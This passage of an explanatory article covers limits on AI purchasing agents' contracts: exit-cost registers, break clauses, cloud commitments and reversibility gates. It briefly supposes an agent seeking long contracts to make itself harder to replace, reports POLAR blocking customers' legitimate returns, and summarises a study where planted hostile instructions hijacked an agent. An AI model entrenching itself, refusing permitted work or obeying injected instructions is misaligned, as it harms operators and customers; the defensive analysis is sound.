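Neither company used a language model to make its commitments. Knight's router repeated one action because of a fault in fixed code. Zillow's algorithm estimated prices for a standard type of purchase, and people checked the homes and chose how fast to buy. Neither system negotiated by email or agreed to unfamiliar terms, and no customer could have talked either into a bad deal, as Anthropic's employees did with Claudius. The two cases therefore can't show how often an AI agent will sign bad contracts or how bad those contracts will be.

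These cases are also famous because the losses were enormous. Many firms have presumably stopped a faulty ordering program and paid very little, without anyone writing about it. Knight's loss and Zillow's forecast both came close to 7% of the contract value, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of the typical cost of getting out. Knight could sell its shares on a busy stock market within a day or so, while a small business with an unwanted lease may need a year to find a single tenant.

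The cases are more useful as evidence of what happens after a shutdown, which depends little on the kind of program that made the commitments. People who had sold shares to Knight or agreed to sell homes to Zillow had the same rights whatever had gone wrong inside the company.

### Working out the exit cost

The remaining obligation is everything the operator must still pay or do under existing commitments once it has stopped the agent. The exit cost may be much lower. To find it for a given commitment, the operator lists every available way out and works out the same sum for each:

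exit cost of a route = payments still to make + fees for leaving − money recovered

The exit cost is the cost of the cheapest route. Keeping the contract to the end also counts as a route, because the operator may be able to resell what it receives. The sum excludes money the operator has already paid, unless someone will refund it.

Suppose an agent runs a shop that sells imported kitchenware. The owner signed a 36-month lease at $8,000 a month on premises the agent recommended. The agent agreed to buy $5,000 of pans a month for 18 months and subscribed to stock-control software. It also agreed to buy €200,000 later in the year at $1.15 per euro, to protect the shop against a rise in the euro. Six months into the lease, the owner finds that the agent has badly overestimated demand. She stops it and wants to know what it would cost to close the shop.

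She can put the answer in a register, which is a list of every commitment with its exit cost:

| Commitment | Still to pay | Cheapest way out | Where the estimate comes from | Exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease, 30 months left | $240,000 | Relet after six empty months, at $7,000 a month | A local letting agent | $72,000 |
| Supply contract, 12 months left | $60,000 | Cancel for 40% of what is left | The contract | $24,000 |
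| Currency hedge | $230,000, in return for €200,000 | Close it at today's rate | The bank's quote | $10,000 |
| Software subscription, 10 months left | $2,500 | Cancel for a fixed fee | The provider's terms | $500 |
| **Total** | | | | **$106,500** |

The lease takes the most calculation. The shop pays the full $8,000 a month for six months and receives nothing, which comes to $48,000. For the other 24 months a new tenant pays $7,000 a month and the shop covers the remaining $1,000, or $24,000 in all. The total is $72,000, plus the letting agent's fee and any repairs. The owner may also remain liable to the landlord if the new tenant stops paying, so this estimate is less certain than a payment the landlord accepts in return for releasing her completely.

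For the supply contract, the owner should compare the $24,000 cancellation fee with the loss from taking the pans and reselling them. If she could sell the remaining $60,000 worth for $30,000, she would lose $30,000, so cancelling would be cheaper. If another shop offered $45,000, she would lose only $15,000 by keeping the contract, and that would become the exit cost. The two options cost the same at a resale price of $36,000.

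The hedge costs $10,000 to close because the shop agreed to buy 200,000 euros at $1.15 each, and the euro has since fallen to $1.10. As with the café agent's coffee hedge, this cost changes with the market, and another five-cent fall would double it.

### Why the agent's budget is a poor guide

Suppose the owner had given the agent a budget of $100,000. By the time she stops it, the shop has paid $48,000 in rent, $30,000 for pans and $500 for two months of software. The payment records show $78,500 spent and $21,500 left. Getting out of the agent's commitments would cost about five times the remaining budget, but she might conclude from the records that the agent can cost her at most another $21,500.

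The total value of the contracts, by contrast, overstates the problem. The shop still has to pay $302,500 for the lease, the pans and the software, but a new tenant can take over most of the rent and the supplier will accept a fee. Adding the hedge at its full $230,000 would overstate the problem further, since the shop would receive euros worth $220,000 in return.

| Measure | Amount | What it is good for |
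|---|---|---|
| Budget spent | $78,500 | Checking what the agent has already paid |
| Still to pay, without the hedge | $302,500 | Planning cash if the shop stays open and keeps every contract |
| Exit cost | $106,500 | Deciding whether to leave, and how much money to keep in reserve |

The measures can also rank the same contracts differently. The hedge does not appear in the budget because the agent has spent nothing on it, but it costs 20 times as much to leave as the software subscription. A long lease on a street with a waiting list of tenants may cost less to leave than a short lease on a building nobody else wants. An owner who reviews only the agent's largest payments could easily miss the commitments that cost the most to leave.

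The owner also may not have to pay the full $106,500, which is the cost of ending every contract. If she replaces the agent and keeps trading, she will still need the premises and probably some of the pans. She can then end just the contracts that would cost more to keep than to end.

### If the premises stay empty for a year

The total depends heavily on how quickly the owner finds a tenant. If the new tenant pays $7,000 a month and the premises are empty for *v* months, the exit cost of the lease is:

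$8,000 × *v* + $1,000 × (30 − *v*) = $30,000 + $7,000 × *v*

Each extra empty month therefore adds $7,000. The other three commitments come to $34,500 in every case:

| Months empty | Exit cost of the lease | Total for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | $64,500 |
| 6 | $72,000 | $106,500 |
| 12 | $114,000 | $148,500 |
| 30 (no tenant found) | $240,000 | $274,500 |

The cost also depends on the new rent. If the owner finds a tenant after six months who will pay only $6,000, the monthly gap doubles for 24 months and leaving the lease costs $96,000. She might still accept that tenant, because waiting four more months for one at $7,000 would bring the cost to $100,000.

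Delay also costs the owner money. If she leaves the premises unused for a month before contacting a letting agent, she pays $8,000 in rent while the cost of exiting the lease falls by only $1,000, so she loses $7,000. She should contact a letting agent as soon as she decides to close, even if she is still arguing with the pan supplier.

She should also be careful about adding up four separate best guesses, because a weak local economy could both leave the premises empty for a year and make the pans harder to resell. If reletting takes 12 months and the euro falls to $1.05, the total reaches $158,500, which is a more sensible reserve than $106,500. Estimates can also be too high. Zillow's write-downs came to less than half the loss it had forecast.

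### Keeping the register current

The owner will find this much easier if she starts the register before anything goes wrong. The agent can draft each entry, but someone else should check it against the signed contract, the email account and the bank statements, because an agent that has misunderstood a contract will probably also record it wrongly. The exit cost for the lease should come from someone who knows the local market. The owner also needs to know when each figure was last checked, particularly for the hedge.

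Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but according to the SEC, these did not count outstanding orders. The shop's equivalent of an outstanding order is an offer that the agent has sent and a seller can still accept. If the agent has offered $6,000 for shelving, that offer belongs in the register until the seller refuses it or the owner withdraws it. Each entry should also name the agent that made the commitment, because Knight's staff lost time trying to work out where the positions in a shared account had come from.

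The owner's limit should appear next to the total, because Knight's staff had to remember theirs. If she is willing to risk $100,000, the shop passed that limit when its exit cost reached $106,500, even though the agent was still within its budget. She should get an alert before that happens. Knight's 97 emails are a good reason to send the alert to a named person who knows what to do, and to test now and then whether that person reads it.

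## Limit how long a contract runs and agree the way out

The owner of the kitchenware shop faced a bill of $106,500 because her contracts still had many months to run and were expensive to leave. She could have bargained for shorter terms and cheaper exits before signing, while the landlord and the pan supplier still wanted her business. They would probably have charged her for both. Whether that was worth paying depended on how much she expected to learn about her agent and her customers once the shop opened.

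### What flexibility is worth

Economists first worked out the value of keeping a choice open in studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, studied irreversible choices. In the simplest version, a planner can develop a piece of land now and never be able to restore it, or wait and decide later, when she will know more about what the land is worth in each use. A planner who compares only the average benefits overlooks the advantage of waiting and builds too readily.

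Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the value of keeping the choice open, which in simplified form is:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

Here A and B are the later benefits of preserving and developing the land, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. In the first term, the planner learns A and B, then takes the larger. In the second, she must choose before learning them, using only their averages. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns more can still make the choice she would have made anyway. The difference doesn't depend on her disliking risk.

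Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%.

1. If the firm builds now, its future sales are worth $1,100 in today's money. After the $800 cost, it gains $300.
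2. If the firm waits a year and the price rises, the factory will be worth $1,650, a gain of $850. If the price falls, the factory will be worth only $550, so the firm doesn't build and loses nothing.
3. The average gain from waiting is therefore $425 next year, or $386 today.

The freedom to wait is worth $86, even though the firm gives up a year's sales to get it. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost sales would matter more than the risk of a low price. Pindyck later developed the theory in a 1994 book with Avinash Dixit, and Fisher showed that their measure is formally equivalent to the environmental one.

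A business often can't wait to buy. A café chain that needs coffee this month, for example, can still sign a short contract now and decide about the rest of the year later. The higher price per kilo corresponds to the factory's lost sales. In return, the chain learns how much coffee it sells and how well its agent buys.

Fisher notes that being able to postpone a decision is useful only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting, and that what she learns is useful only if she can still act on it. A café chain that pays extra for the right to cancel monthly therefore gains almost nothing if it never reviews its agent's orders.

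The theory has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that uncertainty favours flexibility in more situations than economists had generally recognised, but not for someone who is very reluctant to accept less now to get more later. A business that can barely pay this quarter's bills may be in a similar position, and could reasonably take a discount today even if doing so limits its choices next year.

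### Set a maximum term and a maximum exit cost

The simplest limit is a maximum term. An operator might let a new agent sign contracts of up to three months, and of up to a year once it has made good purchases for six months. If the operator replaces the agent's model, the maximum should go back to three months, because the good record belongs to the old model. The limit works whatever the agent's reason for wanting a long contract, even if it wants to make itself harder to replace.

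Any limit on a contract's length has to count the notice period. A monthly contract that requires twelve months' notice is effectively a one-year contract, but an agent that reads only the heading could treat it as a short one.

But a short contract can still be ruinous. An agent limited to contracts of up to three months could order 40 tonnes of coffee for delivery next week. The operator therefore also needs a limit on the total exit cost of everything the agent has agreed to. Before each new contract, a person or system other than the agent adds its exit cost to the total in the register, and the agent may sign only if the new total is within the limit.

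The shop owner was willing to risk $100,000. On the day the shop opened, leaving the lease would have cost $78,000, made up of six empty months at $8,000 and then 30 months of covering a $1,000 monthly gap in rent. Cancelling the 18-month pan contract that day, at 40% of what was left, would have cost another $36,000. A limit on exit costs would have stopped the pan contract because the total was $114,000, but a spending limit would have allowed it because the first payment was only $5,000. An 11-month contract on the same terms would have just fitted within the exit-cost limit, because its cancellation fee would have started at $22,000.

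Leaving a contract tends to be most expensive at the start. In this example, the cancellation fee is highest on the first day, when the owner knows least about how many pans she will sell.

For an open position such as a hedge, the operator should instead enter what leaving would cost after a large market move, because leaving costs almost nothing when the agent first makes the contract. If the euro fell ten cents against the dollar, leaving the shop's €200,000 hedge would cost $20,000.

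Cloud computing customers already track a number related to exit cost. IBM's *Commitment Nomenclature Definitions* describes "remaining commitment cost" as everything the customer owes from today until its last commitment expires. The two amounts are close only if the customer has stopped using the service and can't cancel or resell any of its commitments.

### Make contracts end by themselves

Automatic renewal is particularly risky when an agent manages the contracts. Suppose the shop's $250-a-month software subscription renews for another year unless the owner gives 60 days' notice. If the agent was tracking that deadline, the owner may miss it after she stops the agent, and the shop would then owe another $3,000. The agent should therefore accept only contracts that end unless a person renews them.

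This rule can also cost a business money if it forgets to renew. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains that when one of its discounted plans expires, the customer pays the ordinary price until it buys another. At a discount of 28%, a customer that uses $10,000 of computing a month at ordinary prices would pay $2,800 extra for each month it forgot. Forgetting to renew fire insurance could cost far more. For services the business can't do without, it is safer to let the contract continue month by month, with a month's notice to leave.

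Contracts should also end at different times. If the café chain signs one contract for 120 kg a month, it will probably be bound for the full amount whenever it discovers a fault. If it signs three yearly contracts for 40 kg a month each, starting four months apart, one will always end within four months, and the chain can then reduce its order by a third without paying anyone. But contracts that are useless without each other should end together. Otherwise, a shop owner who rents a separate storeroom could have to pay for it for a year after the shop has closed.

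### Agree what leaving will cost

An operator can leave nearly any contract by breaking it and paying damages, but a court may have to decide how much the seller has lost. Both sides save trouble by agreeing a maximum beforehand. If the shop had capped the pan supplier's fee at three months' purchases ($15,000), the total cost of leaving on the first day would have been $93,000, within the owner's limit. After six months, the cap would still have saved her $9,000.

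The right to pass a contract on can be worth even more. The $72,000 estimate for the lease assumed that the owner could find another tenant. If the lease forbade this and the landlord made no exception, she would owe all $240,000 of the remaining rent. She should ask for the right to sublet (rent the premises to someone else while remaining the landlord's tenant) and the right to assign (transfer the lease itself). Landlords usually want to approve the new tenant, so the lease should bar them from refusing without a good reason. It should also state whether the owner remains liable if the new tenant stops paying.

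### Work out what a break clause is worth

A break clause lets a party end a contract early on stated notice and at a stated price. If the landlord had offered the shop a break clause with three months' notice in return for 5% more rent, the rent would have been $8,400 a month instead of $8,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore interest and assume that the owner either discovers the problem at month 6 and closes the shop, or stays for the full 36 months.

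| | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rent in the first six months | $0 | 6 × $400 = $2,400 |
| Leaving at month 6 | $72,000, with a new tenant after six months | 3 × $8,400 = $25,200 |
| **Total if she leaves** | **$72,000** | **$27,600** |
| **Total if she stays** | **$0** | **36 × $400 = $14,400** |

The clause saves her $44,400 if she leaves and costs her $14,400 if she stays. If *p* is the chance that she will leave, the clause breaks even when:

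*p* × $44,400 = (1 − *p*) × $14,400

*p* = $14,400 ÷ $58,800, or about 24%

She should therefore take the clause if she thinks there is more than about a 24% chance that she will leave. If she expects the premises to stay empty for 12 months, leaving without the clause would cost $114,000, so the clause would save $86,400 and the break-even chance would fall to $14,400 ÷ $100,800, or about 14%.

The chance should cover every reason she might want to leave the lease, whether the agent overestimated demand, a new competitor opened or she fell ill. She only needs to judge whether the chance is clearly above or below a quarter.

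She can also work backwards to find the highest premium she should accept. If the chance of leaving is 10%, the clause is worth about $144 a month, or 1.8% of the rent. At 50%, it is worth about $1,067 a month, or 13%. A cautious owner might pay more, because a $72,000 bill could bankrupt her and an extra $400 a month probably won't.

The clause saves her less if she discovers the problem later. At month 24 it saves only $19,200, because she has paid the higher rent for longer and the lease has only a year left. A landlord who refuses a rolling break might agree to a single one at month 12. With no increase in rent, that break would still save her $24,000 if she discovered the problem at month 6, because she would pay six more months' rent and then leave.

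Break clauses often have conditions, and courts can be strict about them. In *Riverside Park v NHS Property Services* (2016), an English tenant could use its break clause only if it left the offices empty. It left partitions and other fittings behind, so it failed to end the lease. An operator should note the conditions in the register with the notice date, and have a person rather than the agent serve the notice.

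### Match the cancellation window to the detection lag

Some sellers let a buyer cancel for free for a few days after signing. This helps only if the operator notices the fault before the cancellation window closes. Let *W* be the length of the window, *L* the detection lag and *R* the time the operator needs to react, all in days. The agent makes its first faulty contract on day 0.

1. The operator notices the fault on day *L* and sends its cancellations on day *L* + *R*.
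2. It can cancel a contract signed on day *s* until day *s* + *W*.
3. It can therefore cancel that contract only if *s* + *W* is at least *L* + *R*.
4. For the first faulty contract, *s* is 0. To cancel everything, the operator needs *W* to be at least *L* + *R*.

Suppose the window is 14 days, the lag is 20 days and the operator takes 2 days to react. The operator sends its cancellations on day 22, in time for contracts signed on day 8 or later. Contracts from the first 8 days of the fault stay binding. If the agent signed one $3,000 contract a day, the business would be left with $24,000 in binding contracts.

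The operator could ask every seller for a 22-day window, but shortening the lag is usually easier. If someone checks the agent's contracts once a week and catches the fault at the first check, the lag is at most 7 days. With 2 days to react, a 9-day window is enough. Checks sometimes miss faults, so the operator should plan for a slow detection rather than an average one.

Cancellation windows work best for errors visible in the contract itself, such as an extra zero. The café manager noticed hers in three days. Nobody could have seen from the pan contract that the agent had overestimated demand, and the shop owner took six months to find out. No seller is likely to offer a free window that long, so she needed a short term or a break clause.

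A return window can also be shorter than it looks. AWS sells Savings Plans, in which a customer promises to spend a set amount per hour for one or three years in exchange for lower prices. According to AWS's *Returning a purchased Savings Plan*, a customer can return a plan within seven days, but only in the calendar month of purchase. A customer who buys a plan on the last day of June therefore has less than a day to return it. An operator can avoid this by barring its agent from buying plans in the last week of a month.

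AWS also accepts returns only of plans for $100 an hour or less. A customer could cancel a three-year plan at $100 an hour, which totals about $2.6 million, in the first week, but a plan at $101 an hour would be final from the start. The version of AWS's *Quotas and restrictions* for its China regions limits each management account to ten returns per calendar year, so an agent that buys a dozen small plans by mistake could use up the allowance. Only users with the right permission can return a plan, so the employee who stops the agent should have that permission before anything goes wrong.

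A specialist quoted in CIO Dive thinks seven days should be enough for experienced cloud customers to correct their mistakes, provided they already have good systems for tracking their spending.

### Cloud discounts for one and three years

Cloud computing is a good example for comparing the price of flexibility with its benefits, because sellers publish their discounts and software already buys commitments without a person choosing each one. Google Cloud's *Committed use discounts (CUDs) for Compute Engine* lists discounts of 28% for a one-year commitment and 46% for a three-year commitment on most machine types covered by its flexible plans. The customer can't cancel and must pay the agreed amount every hour, even if it doesn't use the machines.

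Suppose an agent runs an online service that needs $10,000 of computing a month at ordinary prices. A one-year plan costs $7,200 a month and a three-year plan $5,400. The operator may want to close the service before either ends:

| Service closes after | No commitment | One-year plans, renewed while needed | One three-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $60,000 | $86,400 | $194,400 |
| 18 months | $180,000 | $172,800 | $194,400 |
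| 24 months | $240,000 | $172,800 | $194,400 |
| 36 months | $360,000 | $259,200 | $194,400 |

The first one-year plan pays for itself if the service lasts nearly nine months. The three-year plan is cheaper than yearly renewals only if the service lasts more than two years. An agent told only to find the lowest hourly price would still choose the three-year plan every time.

AWS also charges for the freedom to change machines or regions. According to AWS's *Savings Plans FAQs*, customers can save up to 66% with a plan that covers many types of machine in any region, or up to 72% if they commit to one family of machines in one region. AWS sells its database plans only for one-year terms, with savings of up to 35%.

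ProsperOps, which the software firm Flexera owns, automatically buys commitments like these for its customers. It manages over $7 billion of cloud spending a year, according to its *Autonomous Cloud Cost Optimization for AWS, Azure & Google Cloud*. Businesses are evidently willing to let software commit them for years. But ProsperOps' program follows fixed mathematical rules to buy standard products at published prices, and sellers have no way to persuade it, so its record is little evidence of how an AI agent would handle a lease.

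The company buys many small commitments with staggered end dates and claims that this reduces lock-in from years to months. *Introducing Commitment Lock-In Risk*, by its co-founder Carlin (2024), describes how to measure lock-in. The customer averages the time left on all its commitments, weighted by size, then takes the highest value that average will reach if the customer replaces each commitment as it expires. A single one-year plan scores 12 months and a single three-year plan scores 36. In Carlin's example, the one-year plan saves 20% and the three-year plan saves 35%, so the customer gets 1.75 times the saving for three times the lock-in.

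Staggering improves the score without reducing the discount. Suppose a customer splits its one-year commitment into 12 equal plans and buys one each month. Just after a purchase, the plans have 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 1 month left, an average of 6.5 months. But a commitment of $10 an hour scores the same as one of $10,000 an hour, so an operator still needs a limit on exit cost.

Human buyers use similar methods. *Strategic AWS Cloud Commitment Management in the FinOps Framework*, a paper contributed to the FinOps Foundation, an industry association, recommends putting 60% of commitments into three-year plans and 40% into one-year plans. The buyer adds a small one-year plan each month as usage grows and stops if usage falls. The advice assumes at least 12 months of usage records. For less experienced buyers, the paper suggests starting with about 70% in one-year plans. This fits the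 option-value argument, since a buyer with less information has more to gain by waiting.

Exit rights can disappear if they depend on the seller's policy. Microsoft refunds cancelled reservations for its cloud service, Azure, up to $50,000 in any 12 months. It charges no fee now, but warns that it might. Customers can also exchange some reservations for others. According to Licensing School's *Changes to the Azure Reservation exchange policy* (2026), Microsoft will end exchanges for many new reservations on February 1, 2027, while existing ones will get one more exchange after that date. An operator should therefore record whether an exit is a term of the contract or a policy that the seller can change.

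An exchange may not reduce the commitment either. Under Microsoft's *Self-service trade-in for savings plans*, a customer can swap a reservation for a savings plan, but the plan must be worth at least as much as the payments left on the reservation. A customer with 18 payments of $100 left must commit at least $1,800. Microsoft treats savings plans as final, so a customer who swaps gives up any right to a refund.

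"Cancel at any time" can also be misleading. According to ProsperOps's AWS listing, customers can end the service at any time but must pay a final fee based on up to 12 months of future savings from the commitments it manages. An agent comparing offers should check what a customer owes after cancelling.

### Time limits on government and consumer contracts

For over a century, the US government has limited how long its own officials can commit it. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials may not promise money before Congress has provided it, unless a law allows them to. GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, concludes that agencies therefore need a specific law before they can sign contracts that run for several years.

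The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle to leases in *Leiter v. United States* (1926). Officials had rented premises for several years, but Congress had provided money for only one. The landlord's trustees sued for unpaid rent and lost. The court held that the lease bound the government only for the first year. For each later year, Congress had to provide the rent and an official had to actively continue the lease.

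Congress has since allowed longer contracts under conditions that an operator could copy. Under the U.S. Code's *Multiyear contracts* section, an agency may buy goods or services for up to five years if its need is reasonably firm. When it signs, the agency must have money for at least the first year and for the estimated cost of ending the contract early. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* explains that this is an exception to the usual rule that a year's money can pay only for that year's needs.

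The government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, also include a version of the exit-cost limit. *Subpart 17.1* defines a "cancellation ceiling", the most that a contractor can receive if the agency cancels. The agency can cancel by announcing that it has no money for the next year or by failing to confirm that it has, so the contract ends by default instead of renewing automatically. If the ceiling is above $10 million, the agency must notify Congress and wait 30 days before awarding the contract, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §3903*.

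A café chain could adopt nearly the same system. It would set aside the exit cost when its agent signs a contract, write a ceiling into the contract, and require a manager to confirm each new period. But the government could rely on the limits on its officials in *Leiter* because those limits are public law, and people who deal with the government have to find out about them. The chain's own rules are private, so it has to put its limit in the contract.

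Lawmakers have set maximum terms for some consumer contracts too. In the European Union, a phone or internet provider can't tie a consumer to a contract for more than 24 months. The same limit protects very small businesses unless they agree to give it up, so it could cover a small café whether a person or an agent placed the order. Once such a contract renews automatically, the customer can leave at any time with a month's notice.

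Germany has applied a similar rule to many other standard-form consumer contracts, such as gym memberships, since March 2022. The first term can last at most two years. After that, the contract can continue only for an indefinite period, and the consumer can end it on a month's notice. Before the reform, a contract could renew for a year at a time. The German rule is a good model for an agent's contracts because forgetting a date neither cuts off the service nor commits the customer for another year.

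These limits were designed for people who sign standard terms without much thought, and a two-year contract can still be far too long for a new agent. But sellers can do business under such limits, as phone companies across Europe do, although customers presumably pay for some of the flexibility through higher prices.

### When the other party wants a firm promise

The main objection to these limits is that other businesses value firm promises. A landlord with a three-year tenant can borrow against the rent, and a roaster with a one-year order can buy beans in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the right to be sued gives a company the power to make a promise. An operator whose agent can leave every contract at will may be unable to get good terms. Some sellers will refuse altogether, and a request for an easy exit may make them suspect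 that the buyer expects trouble.

When a short contract ends, the other side may also demand worse terms to renew it. Suppose the shop owner spends $50,000 on shelves, lighting and a sign, then has to renew her lease after a year. The landlord knows that moving would waste most of that money, and can ask for a much higher rent. A supplier can do the same if the shop has built its range around one brand of pan.

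The owner can often deal with the first problem by asking for two prices, one for a fixed term and one with a right to leave. She can then compare the difference with what the right to leave is worth to her, as in the break-clause calculation. If the landlord wants 20% more rent for the clause, the owner should probably refuse it and either take the fixed lease or look for other premises.

She can also offer the other party what it needs. Suppose the roaster has to buy a $6,000 grinder to supply the café chain. He may ask for a three-year contract, but a cancellation fee that starts at $6,000 and falls by $500 a month would protect his investment just as well. The chain's exit cost would be small and known in advance, and after a year it could leave without paying.

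The owner can ask for an option to extend the lease at a rent agreed in advance. A one-year lease with two such one-year options lets her stay for three years but commits her to only one. The landlord takes on the risk that she will leave if rents fall and stay if they rise, so he will charge for it. A limit on rent increases at renewal should cost her less, though it gives her less protection.

Long contracts still suit some purposes. If a business has bought about the same amount of electricity every month for five years, it has little to learn by waiting, and a fixed price protects it against increases. A restaurant that spends heavily on a kitchen needs a lease long enough to earn the money back. A firm may also have to commit quickly to a market with room for only one supplier, an exception Pindyck mentions.

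Employment contracts need particular care, because a short contract moves the risk from the operator to the worker. If an operator hires people on monthly contracts in case its agent turns out badly, they lose their income when the experiment fails. Andon Labs avoided this by guaranteeing its shop workers' pay.

In all these cases, the operator can restrict its agent to short contracts and have a person sign the long one. The business still gets the discount or the secure premises, and someone who knows its plans decides how long it will need them. The agent can still collect the quotations beforehand, provided it asks for each one with and without a right to end the contract early.

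## Sort actions by how far they can be undone and hold the rest

An operator that wants only people to sign long contracts can put a gate between its agent and the tools that send emails and place orders. The gate is a program that checks each tool call, then passes it, refuses it or holds it for a person to approve. While the gate holds an order, the operator can withdraw it by deleting a draft. The hard part is choosing which calls to hold, because an agent that needed approval for every call, even to read a price list, would be much less useful.

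### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five reversibility classes by how far an action can be undone, who can undo it and at what cost. The last column below adds a purchasing example for each class.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act | Reading a price list |
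| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Act, then tell someone | Editing a draft order |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance | Booking a room that the hotel will cancel for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Signing a lease that only the landlord can end early |
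| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act alone | Sending a supplier confidential sales figures |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The operator can put that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A draft order meets all three, but a signed order that has reached the supplier fails the third and usually the second. A binding contract is therefore R2 at best, even if the supplier allows free cancellation for a week.

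The gate treats any call it does not recognise as R4. The operator can write rules that put particular forms of a call in a lower class, but Waghmare and Sufi advise that each rule should look for a specific safe form rather than the absence of an obvious danger word. For example, a gate for purchases should put an order in a lower class when it finds a term that allows free cancellation until a stated date, not when the order merely lacks the word "non-refundable".

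To test the classes, Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. The standard already lets toolmakers attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". The researchers could convert these hints into classes for 481 of the tools, and the results differed from their own labels for 118. Following the hints would have let a call through in 20 cases where the researchers' label required approval, and would have required approval in 41 cases where the label let the call through. The hints also cannot show that an action can be undone for a price, so the conversion put all 13 R2 tools in the comparison in the wrong class. Most orders with a cancellation fee belong in R2.

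The researchers' own labels are not a reliable standard either. The researchers wrote them with AI assistance, and when one of them later rated 148 of the tools, only 75 ratings matched the original labels. Almost all the others were stricter. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which are probably the hardest to place, so agreement might be higher across the full list. Many of the differences came from unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen a change before someone reversed it. An operator that labels its own tools should write these assumptions down.

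### What the gate caught in recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did office, banking and customer service tasks. In 949 of the runs, the material that the agent read contained planted hostile instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and in 29 the researchers could identify the call that did the damage. They compared their gate with two simpler rules:

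| Rule | Damaging calls held, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs with no request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity calls only | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask before any call that changes something | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The gate caught more calls than the simple second rule only because it treated web requests as a possible leak, since a request for a web page can carry private data out of the business. When the researchers counted web requests as ordinary reading, the gate caught only 18 calls, the same number as the second rule. An agent has to send, click or sign something to make a contract, so the second rule would probably stop unwanted contracts about as well as the gate.

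The replay also covers only one model from early 2025, and it cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal or whether a person would have refused. It left out the budget for R2 actions, the feature most likely to spare a manager from approving small orders.

### Scores instead of classes

Researchers were trying to measure reversibility long before language models could make purchases. In classical planning, an action counts as reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *POLAR*). Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, later trained programs to estimate reversibility. A 2017 system learned to estimate how well it could get back to its starting point. A 2021 system learned which of two events normally comes first, since a change that only ever happens in one direction is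 probably hard to reverse. These methods need a lot of practice, which no business can let its agent do on real leases.

Kang and colleagues instead have a person write down in advance what would undo each tool's effects. Before the agent makes a change, their system, POLAR, looks for a complete sequence of undo steps and scores each one between 0 and 1. An exact reversal gets the weight *w*, which reflects how sure the author is that it works. A step that leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, gets less:

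step score = *w* × (1 − loss)

An irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose the author is certain that the kitchenware shop can cancel an order, so *w* is 1. A 10% fee counts as a loss of 0.1, so the order scores 0.9 and POLAR allows it. The 40% fee in the shop's pan contract would reduce the score to 0.6, and POLAR would refuse the order.

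Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six fairly small models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The clearest gains came from weaker models on the airline tasks. At the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may have been entitled to. The average score for the model gpt-oss-120B there fell from 0.455 to 0.213. In a further test on the airline tasks, a version that refused nearly every change did about as well as the full system, so the gains may have come from refusing more often.

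The score also has two weaknesses for contracts. It measures loss as a proportion, so a 10% fee on $400 counts the same as a 10% fee on $400,000. And because only the weakest step matters, 50 orders that each carry a 10% fee score no worse than one such order. A limit on total exit cost, described earlier, avoids both problems.

### One signing tool, four contracts

Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent can use an electronic signature service. It makes the same call every time, but the consequences depend on the document:

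| Contract | Way out | Class | Exit cost on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping software at $50 a month | A month's notice | R2 | $50 |
| Pans at $5,000 a month for 18 months | A fee of 40% of what is left | R2 | $36,000 |
| Premises at $8,000 a month for three years | A new tenant, with the landlord's consent | R3 | About $78,000 |
| Paper bags printed with the shop's name | None | R4 | $80 |

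No single label for the signing tool would fit all four contracts. Labelling it R4 would be safe, but a person would then have to approve the bookkeeping software. Classifying each contract correctly is not enough either, because the pans and the software are both R2, although leaving the pans contract costs 720 times as much as leaving the software contract. The bags are in the strictest class and cost only $80. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes do not replace a judgment of how serious an action is.

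They found a similar problem with a much simpler tool. When an agent closed a browser tab containing an unsent draft, whether the text could be recovered depended on the browser, the type of text box and the recovery method. Labeling "close tab" as either reversible or irreversible would therefore have been wrong in some cases.

The gate therefore has to read the contract as well as the name of the tool. To work out the exit cost, it needs at least the total price, the end date, the notice period, any automatic renewal, and the fee and deadline for cancelling. If any of these is missing, the gate should hold the contract for a person to review. For regular suppliers, someone can enter the terms once. For a new contract, a second AI model could extract them, but it may misread them or be misled by the seller's summary. The operator should let the gate use that model's output only when the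 operator can afford to lose the contract's total price.

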